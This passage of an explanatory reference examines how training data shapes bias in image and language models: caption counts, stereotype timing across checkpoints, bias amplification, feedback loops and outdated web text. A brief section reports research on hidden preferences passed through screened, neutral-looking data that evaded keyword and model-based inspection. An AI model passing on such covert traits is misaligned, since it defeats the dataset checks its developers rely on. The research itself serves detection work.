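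A caption describes a whole picture, so someone in a picture captioned with "murder" could be a detective, a victim or an actor. These counts therefore do not show that the captions called the people criminals. But a model that matches captions to pictures learns the association whichever role the person has.

### What "60 to 70% of gender bias" means

Girrbach and colleagues then used the labels to compare the data with models trained on it. They started with lists of social categories such as "sailor" and "homeowner" and kept those that appeared at least 100 times, which left 2,261 from one list and 356 from another. For each category, they selected the captions that contained the word and whose pictures showed only men or only women. They defined the dataset's bias for that category as the share of these pictures that showed women.

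For CLIP, they measured how much closer the category's word was to pictures of women, $F$, than to pictures of men, $M$:

$$d(c)=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(x,c)-\text{mean}_{y\in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{standard deviation}_{w\in F\cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

For the image generator Stable Diffusion, they asked for pictures of each category, aiming for 100 that showed one person of clear gender, and counted the women. They then fitted a straight line that predicts model bias from dataset bias and calculated how well it fits:

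$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c(b_c-\hat b_c)^2}{\sum_c(b_c-\bar b)^2}$$

Here $b_c$ is the model's bias for category $c$, $\hat b_c$ is the line's prediction and $\bar b$ is the average bias over all categories. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, $R^2$ was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on the pictures of men and women used. The highest value, 0.71, came from using pictures from LAION-400M itself. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, $R^2$ was 0.64 and 0.63.

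The figure of 60 to 70% is therefore the share of the *variation between categories* that a straight line accounts for, not the share of a model's biased answers that the data causes. An $R^2$ of 0.64 leaves 36% of the squared error, so the line's typical error is still 60% as large as it would be from guessing the average for every category.

$R^2$ also does not measure the overall level of bias. Suppose women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of the pictures for three categories in the data, and 0%, 30% and 60% in a generator's output. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1, even though the share of women in every category is 20 percentage points lower in the output than in the data.

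The unexplained 30 to 40% has several possible sources. Nonlinearity explains little of it, since fitting curves instead of straight lines raised $R^2$ by only one to three points. Some of the remainder is probably noise, because a share estimated from 100 generated pictures can easily be off by five points. Girrbach and colleagues put more weight on indirect association, in which a word picks up a gender from other words that often accompany it. Language models respond to this kind of link. *Guilt by Association* (2026) gave nine models a sentence about a person that mentioned a gender-associated concept, then asked for the person's likely gender. Even when the person was not actively involved with the concept, female-associated concepts raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%.

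Models also apply patterns learned from some words to others. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech-translation systems, which often have to choose between masculine and feminine forms. The training data leaned masculine overall, and so did the systems, but none closely followed the data's proportions for each term. A system that learns that the masculine form is usually right will use it even for a term that is mostly feminine in its training data.

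The results for race were inconclusive because the counts were too small. If a category had the minimum of 100 captions, each for a picture of one person, and matched the collection's usual racial mix, about 28 pictures would show people labelled White, seven would show people labelled Black, and fewer would show each remaining group. People often disagree about these labels, which makes such small counts too unreliable to estimate the dataset's bias.

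Even for gender, a good fit does not prove that these particular captions caused the bias. Occupations that skew female in LAION-400M probably skew female across most of the web, so a model trained on another web collection might fit nearly as well. The Stable Diffusion result is an example, since that model's training data came from parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B.

Comparing models trained on different datasets gives somewhat better evidence about the cause. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 CLIP models built from 26 datasets and 55 architectures. They measured how strongly each model associated groups of people, and things such as flowers and insects, with pleasant or unpleasant words and images. The choice of dataset predicted the results best, and architecture hardly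 mattered. Datasets filtered by neural networks to raise benchmark scores tended to produce more biased models. But the study used models that various developers had already released, and their datasets differed in many ways at once.

### When stereotypes appear in a language model

The best account of timing comes from Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, or copies of a model saved during training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of language models whose training data is public.

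Their main tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, contain pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, after adjusting for length. In principle, 50% means no preference. The table follows the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has a billion parameters, on the 1,677 pairs of CrowS-Pairs.

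| Point in training | Share of pre-training done | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 46.1% |
| Step 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% |
| Step 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% |
| End of pre-training | 100% | 59.7% |
| Final chat model | 100%, plus later stages | 59.7% |

The score rose 12 points in the first 7% of pre-training and less than two in all later training. The untrained model scored 46%, which suggests that 50% is a doubtful neutral point, so the change in the score over time is more informative than its level. Scores for religion and sexual orientation stayed below 50% to the end of pre-training.

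Yahia and colleagues then tested whether the model's preferences followed the corpus. For each pair, they calculated the PMI between the group and the stereotyped word, counting co-occurrences within 40 words, and subtracted the PMI for the alternative. They ranked the pairs by this difference and by the strength of the model's preference, then correlated the two rankings, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no correlation. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was reliably positive on both tests for OLMo 2 and Pythia, and in OLMo 2 it changed little after its initial rise.

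The researchers suggest that models learn stereotypes as part of learning which words go together, which is also how they learn to write fluently. During pre-training, the CrowS-Pairs score rose with the model's ability to predict the last word of a story (a correlation of 0.90). This is weak evidence by itself, because any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate. The pair-by-pair link with PMI is stronger evidence because it concerns *which* stereotypes the model prefers.

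### Changing the data to see what happens

Establishing a cause requires changing the data and training again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2 in *Rewriting History*. They gave the model sentences that mention two professions and a pronoun, and it had to work out which profession the pronoun referred to. They picked professions for which the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it did not. Then they went back to an earlier checkpoint, found every document in the next stretch of training data that mentioned one of those professions, and switched the stereotyped pronouns to the other gender. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the documents.

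The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences shrank in models with one billion and seven billion parameters, for both male- and female-dominated professions. Because repeated runs on the unaltered data gave slightly different results, the researchers averaged over three runs of each kind. The experiment covered only a few hundred steps early in training, but it shows that co-occurrence is a cause of the bias.

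Co-occurrence isn't the only cause. In a parallel experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document in a stretch of training data that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris". The model learned fewer of these facts but still scored 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The learning stopped only when they replaced every document that mentioned *either* half, up to 44% of the data. Evidently, the model could infer many of the links from documents that never stated them, or had learned them earlier.

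Developers rarely edit pronouns, however, and instead add or drop whole sources and tighten or loosen filters. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models, each with a billion parameters, that had the same design and training budget and differed only in their data. Some used Dolma, a corpus that mixes web pages with Reddit posts, code and other sources. Others used web corpora with different amounts of filtering.

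| Training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Dolma without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| Dolma without FLAN (instruction-style tasks) | 55.3% | 61.4% |
| Falcon+CC (web pages) | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by a quality classifier | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline (filtered web pages) | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by the same classifier | 57.3% | 62.9% |
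| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by an educational-quality classifier | 55.4% | 60.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by that classifier | 52.0% | 60.0% |

Removing a source raised some bias scores and lowered others. Without Reddit, the gender scores came closer to 50% on both tests, but the race score rose on one test and fell on the other. Without FLAN, the overall CrowS-Pairs score fell, while the score for stereotypes about physical appearance rose. The same quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 on another. Scores also showed no steady trend across mixtures of Dolma and DCLM-Baseline. On StereoSet, a mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline scored 63.5%, higher than either corpus alone.

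Many of these differences are too small to interpret. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, and each recipe had only one training run. Yahia and colleagues compared ten smaller Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. The overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by up to 3.9 points, and the scores for physical appearance, which are based on 72 pairs, varied by up to 19.4. Removing Reddit or FLAN changed the overall scores by less than 3.9 points.

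The clearest pattern in the table is that bias scores fell as the educational filter became stricter. Keeping 10% and then 3% of DCLM-Baseline lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 55.4% and then 52.0%, with a smaller fall on StereoSet. It would be premature to call this a remedy, because filtering for educational pages also produced FineWeb-Edu, which has almost no text in African American Language (AAL). A model can score closer to 50% because it was trained on less text about a group, without treating the group any better.

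### Post-training and whom a model believes

Yahia and colleagues found that post-training hardly changed the stereotype scores. They also scrambled a model's internal representation of the group named in a sentence, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype, and then restored single pieces of that representation to see which ones brought the preference back. The same places mattered before and after post-training. Pieces from the original model also restored the preference in the chat version, and vice versa.

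They conclude that developers need to tackle bias during pre-training. This goes further than the evidence. The chat models they tested had been through general-purpose post-training, which left the bias unchanged, but training aimed at the bias might still reduce it. The tests also compare the probabilities of fixed sentences, and post-training may change a chatbot's answers to users more than it changes those probabilities.

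Post-training can change how a model uses an association, even if the association remains. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, asked language models to judge claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. Each claim came with an invented profile of the person who posted it. In the closest comparisons, only the job in the profile changed, for example from accountant to line cook, so any difference in the verdict had to come from the job.

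Before post-training, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was about 0.4 percentage points less likely to judge a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job. Afterwards, it was about 0.6 points more likely to do so. The reversal took place during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example conversations. The model could identify the poster's job equally well throughout, but a lower-status job now pushed its answer towards "false" instead of "true".

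The suspicion came from the particular post-training recipe. OLMo 2's post-training is based on Tülu 3, an open set of data and methods. The same suspicion appeared when Tülu 3's developers applied the recipe to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but not when Meta post-trained the same starting model itself. Alibaba's and Mistral's post-training of their own models did not produce it either. AlDahoul and Zaki also measured how much training shifted the models' reactions to irrelevant details, such as a poster's star sign or favourite colour, and counted only effects larger than those shifts.

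The effect is tiny, and in final verdicts it was mostly a loss of the earlier leniency. In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki ran the test on seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none was more suspicious of lower-status posters. They also searched all 866,138 conversations used in the fine-tuning stage but couldn't find the source of the effect. Lower-status jobs appeared in 0.4% of users' messages and professional jobs in 3.1%. No part of the data paired lower-status jobs with doubtful replies, so counting co-occurrences in it would not have predicted the change.

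### Can anyone predict a model's bias from its data?

Researchers can predict some of a model's bias from its training data. Dataset counts give a fair idea of which occupations an image model will treat as female, and swapping pronouns in the data moves a language model's bias in the expected direction. Biderman and colleagues argue that fairness research is still mostly diagnosis. Researchers measure bias in a finished model and then try to reduce it, but they can't say in advance which changes to the data would produce the behaviour they want. This view is too pessimistic if it means that data can't be used to predict bias at all.

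Neither result is a forecast of how much bias a model will have, though. Girrbach and colleagues fitted their line to the outputs of models that were already trained. They found similar fits across 12 CLIP models, so a line fitted to one model might well predict the bias of another, at least for gender and with similar data. To test this properly, researchers would have to publish their predictions before training the model.

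In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of fine-tuning without doing it. People and language models had screened the training examples to remove anything related to a target preference, such as a preference for pandas, yet a model trained on them still acquired that preference. Neither a keyword search nor a language model reading the data detected the problem, and co-occurrence counts would presumably have missed it too.

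Their method runs the training examples through the untrained model and averages its internal activations to get $h$. It then adds $\alpha h$ to the activations while the model answers a question such as "What is your favourite animal?" The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the target.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
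| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two predictions were good. The third got the direction right but would have led a developer to expect a mild preference instead of a near-total one. The fourth was wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also made New York almost disappear from the answers, so something other than the hidden signal was affecting them. Wang and colleagues also reported the best result over a range of values of $\alpha$, and a developer who had not yet trained the model might not know which value to trust. Every example in these datasets carried the signal, whereas real training data would mix a few such examples with many harmless ones.

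So Biderman and colleagues are right that developers most need a way to choose a level of bias and work back to the data that would produce it. For now, training part of the way and measuring the bias is more practical. After 7% of the pre-training run, the smallest OLMo 2 model's overall CrowS-Pairs score was within two points of its final pre-training value. But a single type of bias can take longer to settle. The score for stereotypes about wealth and occupation was 63% at the same point and reached 71% by the end of pre-training.

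## Predictions more skewed than the data, and their reuse as new data

A model's predictions can be more skewed than its training data even when its probabilities match that data. Suppose 70% of similar examples have label A, 30% have label B, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two groups. A well-trained model gives A a probability of 0.7, but a classifier normally returns only the most likely label, so it predicts A for 100% of these examples.

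Developers use the most likely label as the prediction because it is right most often. If A is the correct label in 70% of cases, always answering A is right 70% of the time, while answering A at random in 70% of cases is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female health workers that don't show whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. If two-thirds of such photographs in the training data are labeled "nurse", the most accurate program labels every woman in them a nurse. A program that sampled its answers in proportion to its probabilities would keep the share of nurses at two-thirds.

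Many systems fall between these two. Language models often have a "temperature" setting that can sharpen their probabilities before sampling. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1, which turns a 70/30 split into about 84/16.

### Measuring amplification

Bias amplification is the gap between groups in a model's predictions minus the gap in the data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, derive it from the model's errors. Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ whose true label is favourable and $\hat p_g$ the share for whom the model predicts a favourable label. Every false positive adds a person to the second share and every false negative removes one, so

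$$\hat p_g=p_g+\text{FP}_g-\text{FN}_g$$

Here $\text{FP}_g$ and $\text{FN}_g$ are shares of the whole group, unlike the false positive and false negative rates used earlier. Subtracting the gap in the data from the gap in the predictions gives

$$(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)-(p_A-p_B)=(\text{FP}_A-\text{FP}_B)+(\text{FN}_B-\text{FN}_A)$$

For example, the invented lender from the start of this reference approves 62% of Group A, where 60% of applicants would repay, and 42% of Group B, where 50% would. The gap between the groups grows from 10 points in repayment to 20 points in approvals. Wrong approvals make up 8% of Group A and 3% of Group B, and wrong refusals make up 6% and 11%, so the formula gives (8 − 3) + (11 − 6) = 10 points of amplification.

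Always choosing the most likely label can widen a gap between groups or close it. If 60% of one group and 40% of another have the favourable label, and the model knows only which group a person is in, it predicts that label for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. The gap grows from 20 points to 100. If the shares are 70% and 60%, the model predicts the favourable label for everyone, and the 10-point gap disappears. More informative inputs reduce both effects because they leave fewer uncertain cases for the model to round up or down.

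### Image labels and exam scores

The best-known early measurement is in *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which used imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the people and things involved in it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but a model trained on the collection named a man as the cook only 16% of the time. The gap between women and men grew from 34 percentage points to 68.

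Zhao and colleagues reported the change in the favoured gender's share, which is half the change in the gap. The average change was 5.0 points across all activities and 7.2 points for those in which one gender already had a share above 70%. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, so some large shifts must have pulled up the average. For example, men's share of people serving fell from 40% to 12%, and their share of people tuning something rose from 88% to 100%. In a second task, labelling objects in everyday photographs, the average change was 3.6 points.

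The researchers then reduced the amplification without retraining. Their program made predictions for the whole test set, compared the gender ratio for each activity with the one in the training data, and adjusted the scores until the two were within five points or it ran out of attempts. This cut average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method needs a large batch of predictions at once, and it assumes that the new pictures have the same gender ratios as the training pictures. It also leaves the training data's skew in the predictions, because it adjusts them to match that data.

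Wang and colleagues looked for amplification in automated scoring of the California Science Test, which 13- and 14-year-olds take in eighth grade. Human raters had scored short written answers 0, 1 or 2. About 14% of the answers came from English learners, and top scores were rare among them. The researchers took five questions with roughly 200,000 answers each and trained BERT, a small language model, on 1% of the training portion to simulate a question with little data. By their counts, that sample included only about 5 to 26 top-scoring answers by English learners for each question.

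Human scorers gave top marks to English learners less often than to other students. The model widened this gap on all five questions, by 0.73 to 1.56 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the original gap. Each figure is an average over ten training runs, and all five increases were statistically significant. The effect is small, but a testing agency would use the model to score every student who takes the test.

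Wang and colleagues attribute the amplification to the scarcity of top-scoring answers by English learners, which they argue leads the model to associate top marks with the way native speakers write. They tested this by adding 20 such answers to each training set, using four different ways of obtaining them.

| Added to the training data | Average amplification over the five questions (percentage points) |
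|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.19 |
| 20 more real answers | 0.90 |
| 20 copies of answers already there | 1.17 |
| 20 paraphrases of answers already there | 1.31 |
| 20 generated answers | 0.67 |

To generate answers, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite top-scoring answers by other students in the style of English learners, and a second program discarded those that looked artificial. Overall scoring accuracy hardly changed. The results only partly support the explanation. Real answers clearly helped on three questions, made almost no difference on a fourth and slightly increased amplification on the fifth, and the results varied a lot between runs. Still, the comparison suggests that adding new, varied examples matters more than repeating existing ones, as it did for the rare birds in Waterbirds.

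### The COMPAS ratio

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai measured amplification with a ratio instead of a gap. They trained a logistic regression on ProPublica's Florida data to predict COMPAS's own risk score, divided into high and low, rather than re-arrest. The disparate impact ratio comparing Black people with everyone else was 0.4821 in the data and 0.3755 in the regression's predictions. For Hispanic people, it fell from 0.5912 to 0.5159.

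They describe the first change as an amplification of 20.58%. That number is the growth in the shortfall from parity, which is the distance between the ratio and 1:

$$\frac{(1-0.3755)-(1-0.4821)}{1-0.4821}=\frac{0.1066}{0.5179}=0.2058$$

The ratio itself fell by 22%. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also treat 20.58% as the model's share of the bias, leaving 79.42% to the data. But the model contributed 0.1066 of the final 0.6245 shortfall, or 17%.

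They add that Black people were 2.07 times as likely as white people to have a high-risk label in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions. These numbers are 1 divided by each ratio, which implies that the ratios compare rates of *high-risk* ratings. The usual disparate impact ratio compares favourable outcomes, so the four-fifths threshold they cite does not apply directly.

The ratio between two groups' high-risk rates can also fall while the gap between them narrows. For example, if 40% of one group and 20% of another are high-risk in the data, and a model rates 24% and 9% of them high-risk, the ratio drops from 0.5 to 0.375 but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. This could have happened here, because low scores are more common in the COMPAS data and a model that picks the most likely label tends to underpredict the rarer one. The two ratios alone therefore do not establish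 amplification as defined by the gap.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai infer that COMPAS probably increases the bias in its own training data by at least as much as their regression did. Their experiment can't show this, because it tested whether a regression exaggerates disparities in COMPAS's scores, not whether COMPAS exaggerated disparities in the records behind those scores.

### Image generators

An image generator does not choose a single most likely answer, so in principle it could reproduce the proportions in its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether Stable Diffusion does. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the share of women in these pictures with the share in training images whose captions named the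 occupation. They measured amplification as how much further the generated pictures were from an even split of men and women than the training images were.

The measured amplification of gender bias averaged 12.57 percentage points, but much of this came from a mismatch between prompts and captions. Captions are more likely to state a person's gender when it is unusual for the job. They stated it for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones, while the prompts never did. Women appeared in 25% of all training images of engineers, but in only 10% of those whose captions left gender out. Women were also 10% of the generated engineers, so the model did not amplify the imbalance in training images with captions like the prompt.

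The same word could also have different meanings in captions and prompts. "President" in a caption might refer to the president of a business association, but the model interpreted it as a head of state in a short prompt. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that more closely resembled the prompts.

| Comparison | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
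| Only captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look more faithful to its training data than it is, because when a caption states a gender, the model nearly always draws that gender, which leaves little room for amplification. The figure was 2.05 for captions that do not state a gender. The 4.35 is an average over prompts that ranged from 1.11 for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues' figures exclude occupations whose skew changed direction between training and generation.

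Their argument convincingly explains what the model learned, but it is less reassuring for users, who mostly write short prompts. Someone who asks for an engineer still gets an image of a woman only 10% of the time, even though 25% of the model's training images of engineers showed women. The regression on LAION-400M can't show how large such differences are, because it left out the overall level of bias.

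The settings used to generate a picture also matter. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) kept trained diffusion models fixed and changed only these settings. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. At each step, the program can compute one correction that uses the prompt and one that ignores it, then push the picture further in the direction of the difference between them. One setting, the guidance scale, controls how hard it pushes. A high value gives pictures that fit the prompt better but vary less.

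Roos and colleagues trained image generators on datasets with a known skew. One contained handwritten digits whose background colour usually matched the digit, and another contained faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men. The same trained model could produce pictures that followed the skew less often than the training data did, when run with low guidance and few steps, or more often, when run with high guidance.

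They also asked Stable Diffusion for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps. As the steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women fell from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. Roos and colleagues do not call this amplification, because they had no reliable figure for lawyers in the training data. They object to using the word when researchers have compared a model only with real-world statistics, since a model that copies its training data exactly can still differ from the world.

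As the number of steps increased, picture quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising, so a developer could use fewer steps and get a less skewed result with little loss of quality. The researchers suspect that the small errors from using few steps lead the model to produce rarer kinds of picture, but they have not proved this. They add that changing the settings cannot remove the bias completely.

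### Skewed examples and generated tables

Developers increasingly use a model's output as training data, so a skew in that output can carry over into the next dataset. For instance, when real records are scarce or private, developers can show a language model a few rows of a table and ask it to write more. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave four open models between 20 and 80 example rows and changed the proportions in those rows.

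The share of a racial group in the generated rows rose linearly with its share in the example rows, and more steeply when there were more examples. Showing a model more examples is normally good practice because it makes the output more like the real data, but when the examples are skewed, it also makes the output more skewed.

The models also copied links between attributes. When the researchers raised the share of high earners among the women in the examples and kept it at half for men, the share rose among the generated women and stayed near half for men. In another test, the researchers made high incomes more common for Black women and white men, and less common for white women and Black men. One model reproduced this pattern, which someone checking incomes by sex alone or race alone could easily have missed.

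Generated rows can be skewed even when the examples are an ordinary sample. Given 80 real rows of COMPAS data, the largest of the four models, Qwen-70B, wrote rows in which the rate of favourable outcomes differed by 51 percentage points between Black people and everyone else. A classifier trained on those rows and tested on real people had a gap of 34 points in its predictions, compared with 13 points for one trained on real data. Classifiers trained on rows from the other three models had gaps of 5 to 23 points.

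Recasens and colleagues then made some of the examples deliberately misleading about one group. When they altered 60% of the COMPAS examples, the gap in the predictions of a classifier trained on rows from Mistral-7B grew from 5 points to 35. Its F1 score on real data rose from 0.52 to 0.55, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen a slight improvement. The effect was less consistent on other datasets. On diabetes data the gap shrank for all four models, apparently because the altered examples counteracted an existing difference.

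### Training repeatedly on model output

Taori and Hashimoto worked out how far bias can grow when people post a model's predictions online and its developer later collects them as training data. Suppose each round adds $m$ new examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model, and that training adds at most $\delta$ to whatever bias is in the data. If the model's bias settles at $b$ above the human level, the model-labelled share of the data carries that excess into the next round, and training adds $\delta$ again:

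$$b=\frac{k}{m+k}\,b+\delta\quad\Rightarrow\quad b=\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With equal numbers of human and model labels, the bias can grow to at most twice $\delta$. With nine model labels for every human one, the limit is ten times $\delta$. If people stop adding labels, there is no limit. The result assumes that the pictures or prompts stay the same and only the labels change.

A model's $\delta$ is small if it samples its answers but can be large if it picks the most likely one. Taori and Hashimoto's experiments are consistent with this. Gender bias grew significantly on imSitu, where Zhao and colleagues had already found amplification. In text generation, toxicity and repetition grew much less when the model sampled its words than when it searched for the most likely continuation. Some classifiers that always return the most likely label were also stable, because a network that fits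 its training set exactly can reproduce the mix of labels among cases it is unsure about.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied the harsher case in which each round's model-written text replaces the previous round's data. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then used the model to complete each biography from its opening and trained it further on the results. They repeated this five times.

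After each round, the model read new human-written biographies and had to choose each person's profession from two related options, such as nurse and physician. The gender gap score in the table is the squared difference between men's and women's true positive rates, averaged over the professions, so a lower score means the rates are more equal. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

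| Training round | Perplexity | Gender gap score | Right profession | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 16.1 | 13.2 | 80.1% | 42.1% |
| 1 | 13.6 | 15.8 | 80.8% | 42.0% |
| 2 | 12.8 | 15.4 | 79.7% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 80.5% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 11.5 | 20.4 | 81.9% | 33.8% |
| 5 | 10.6 | 19.4 | 77.4% | 32.1% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness gets worse before the usual measures show serious damage. The first round supports this conclusion, since the gap rose while both accuracy scores held steady. But by the fourth round, when the gap was largest, the MMLU score had dropped by eight points, which a developer tracking it would have noticed. The improvement in perplexity is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, and a model predicts its own writing more easily than human writing.

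Bias did not always increase either. In a second version of the experiment, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. Its gender gap score rose to 18.8 in the second round but was back to 13.5 by the fifth, when its MMLU score was no better than guessing. On the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs, the share of stereotyped choices rose in the first round of both versions but ended close to its starting value. The experiment is weak evidence that group gaps will keep growing, because it used one very small model and the results were mixed, but it is a reason to measure those gaps after every round of training on generated text.

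Counting groups and labels in the generated data could in principle reveal the skew in all these cases, but it can miss a bias, just as keyword searches missed the preference for pandas. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta et al., 2026) describes how one model can pass a preference to another through neutral-looking text on unrelated subjects, so inspecting a model-written dataset can't establish that it is free of that model's biases.

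## Outdated text in training data

A corpus collected today consists mostly of text from earlier years. Web pages usually stay online after the facts on them change, and few authors correct them. Copies on other sites stay online too. A new fact is on no pages at first, and the number grows only as people write about it.

Suppose people write ten pages a month that mention a certain rule. The old version of the rule was in force for 90 months, and the current one has been in force for ten. A crawl that collects all of these pages then contains 900 with the old version and 100 with the current one. If nobody deletes the old pages, it will take another 80 months for the current version to appear on as many pages as the old one.

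Training moves a model towards the proportions in its corpus, as with the pronouns that follow "nurse", so here the model gives the old answer a probability of about 0.9. A chatbot that always picks the most likely answer then gives the outdated one every time. One that samples in proportion to its probabilities gives it 90% of the time, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 99%.

Dates in the text can help a model give the current answer. If 80 of the 1,000 pages mention the current year, and 60 of those have the current answer, the model can learn to prefer that answer when a question also mentions that year. But many questions don't mention a year.

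### The version of Wikipedia a model knows best

Developers usually give a single reported cutoff, the date on which the training data ends. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that most closely matches what the model learned. A model can have one effective cutoff for Wikipedia and another for a newspaper.

To measure it, they took 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed a model's perplexity on the opening 512 tokens of every version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values in each month, and averaged the rest to get $P_m$ for month $m$. They then rescaled the averages:

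$$r_m=\frac{P_m-\min P}{\max P-\min P}$$

The effective cutoff is the month in which $r_m$ is 0. Rescaling lets readers compare the shapes of different models' curves, but it also stretches every curve to the same height, which can hide how strongly each model distinguishes, say, 2017 from 2022. Cheng and colleagues advise reading the result as a spread of dates, since the low point is not always sharp.

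| Models | Wikipedia copy in the training data | Version known best |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | None from wikipedia.org | Around January 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | A few months before RedPajama's |

The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet the model best matched versions of articles from almost four years earlier. The method seems sound because smaller Pythia and LLaMA models gave noisier curves with the same low point as larger ones, and 100 articles gave the same dates as 5,000.

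The researchers also tested *New York Times* articles, grouped by month of publication. Perplexity rose for articles published after early 2020, when the last crawl in those models' data ended. So the reported date was a good guide for news articles, which exist mainly in one version, but not for pages that people keep revising, because the training data contains several versions of the same page.

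### Old pages in new crawls, and copies that slip through

To explain the mismatch, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data for close copies of the Wikipedia articles and matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the copies matched versions from before 2023.

Most of the outdated text came from Common Crawl. A crawl records whatever is online when it runs, including pages that have not been updated for years, and a 2023 crawl contained Wikipedia text going back to 2016. RedPajama's curators used five crawls from 2019 to 2023, so a page that stayed online could enter the data more than once. FalconRW's curators excluded wikipedia.org, but other websites had reproduced enough articles to give the model trained on it an effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

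Removing duplicates should reduce this problem, but deduplication programs often miss copies with trivial differences. C4's rule keeps only one copy of any run of three sentences, yet Cheng and colleagues found two C4 documents that shared such a run and differed only in spacing. Other copies differed only in citation numbers. Two versions of an article from different years may differ by much more, so a program arguably should keep both, but it cannot identify which one is out of date.

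Deduplication can even make a model's knowledge older. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on the Pile, whose curators deliberately included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When Pythia's developers trained a version on the deduplicated Pile, the sharp low point at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier, towards the dates of the stray Wikipedia copies in the web crawls.

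Curators can therefore shift an effective cutoff by repeating the version they want. In the example with 900 old pages, they would have to include each of the 100 current pages nine times to reach an even split. This is practical for Wikipedia, which publishes dated copies, but much harder for ordinary web pages, because curators would first have to work out which ones are current.

An effective cutoff does not predict how a model will answer a particular question. Most sentences in an article may be the same in its 2019 and 2023 versions, so a model can assign slightly higher probability to the 2019 version and still correctly name the winner of a 2022 election.

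### Cutoffs of newer models

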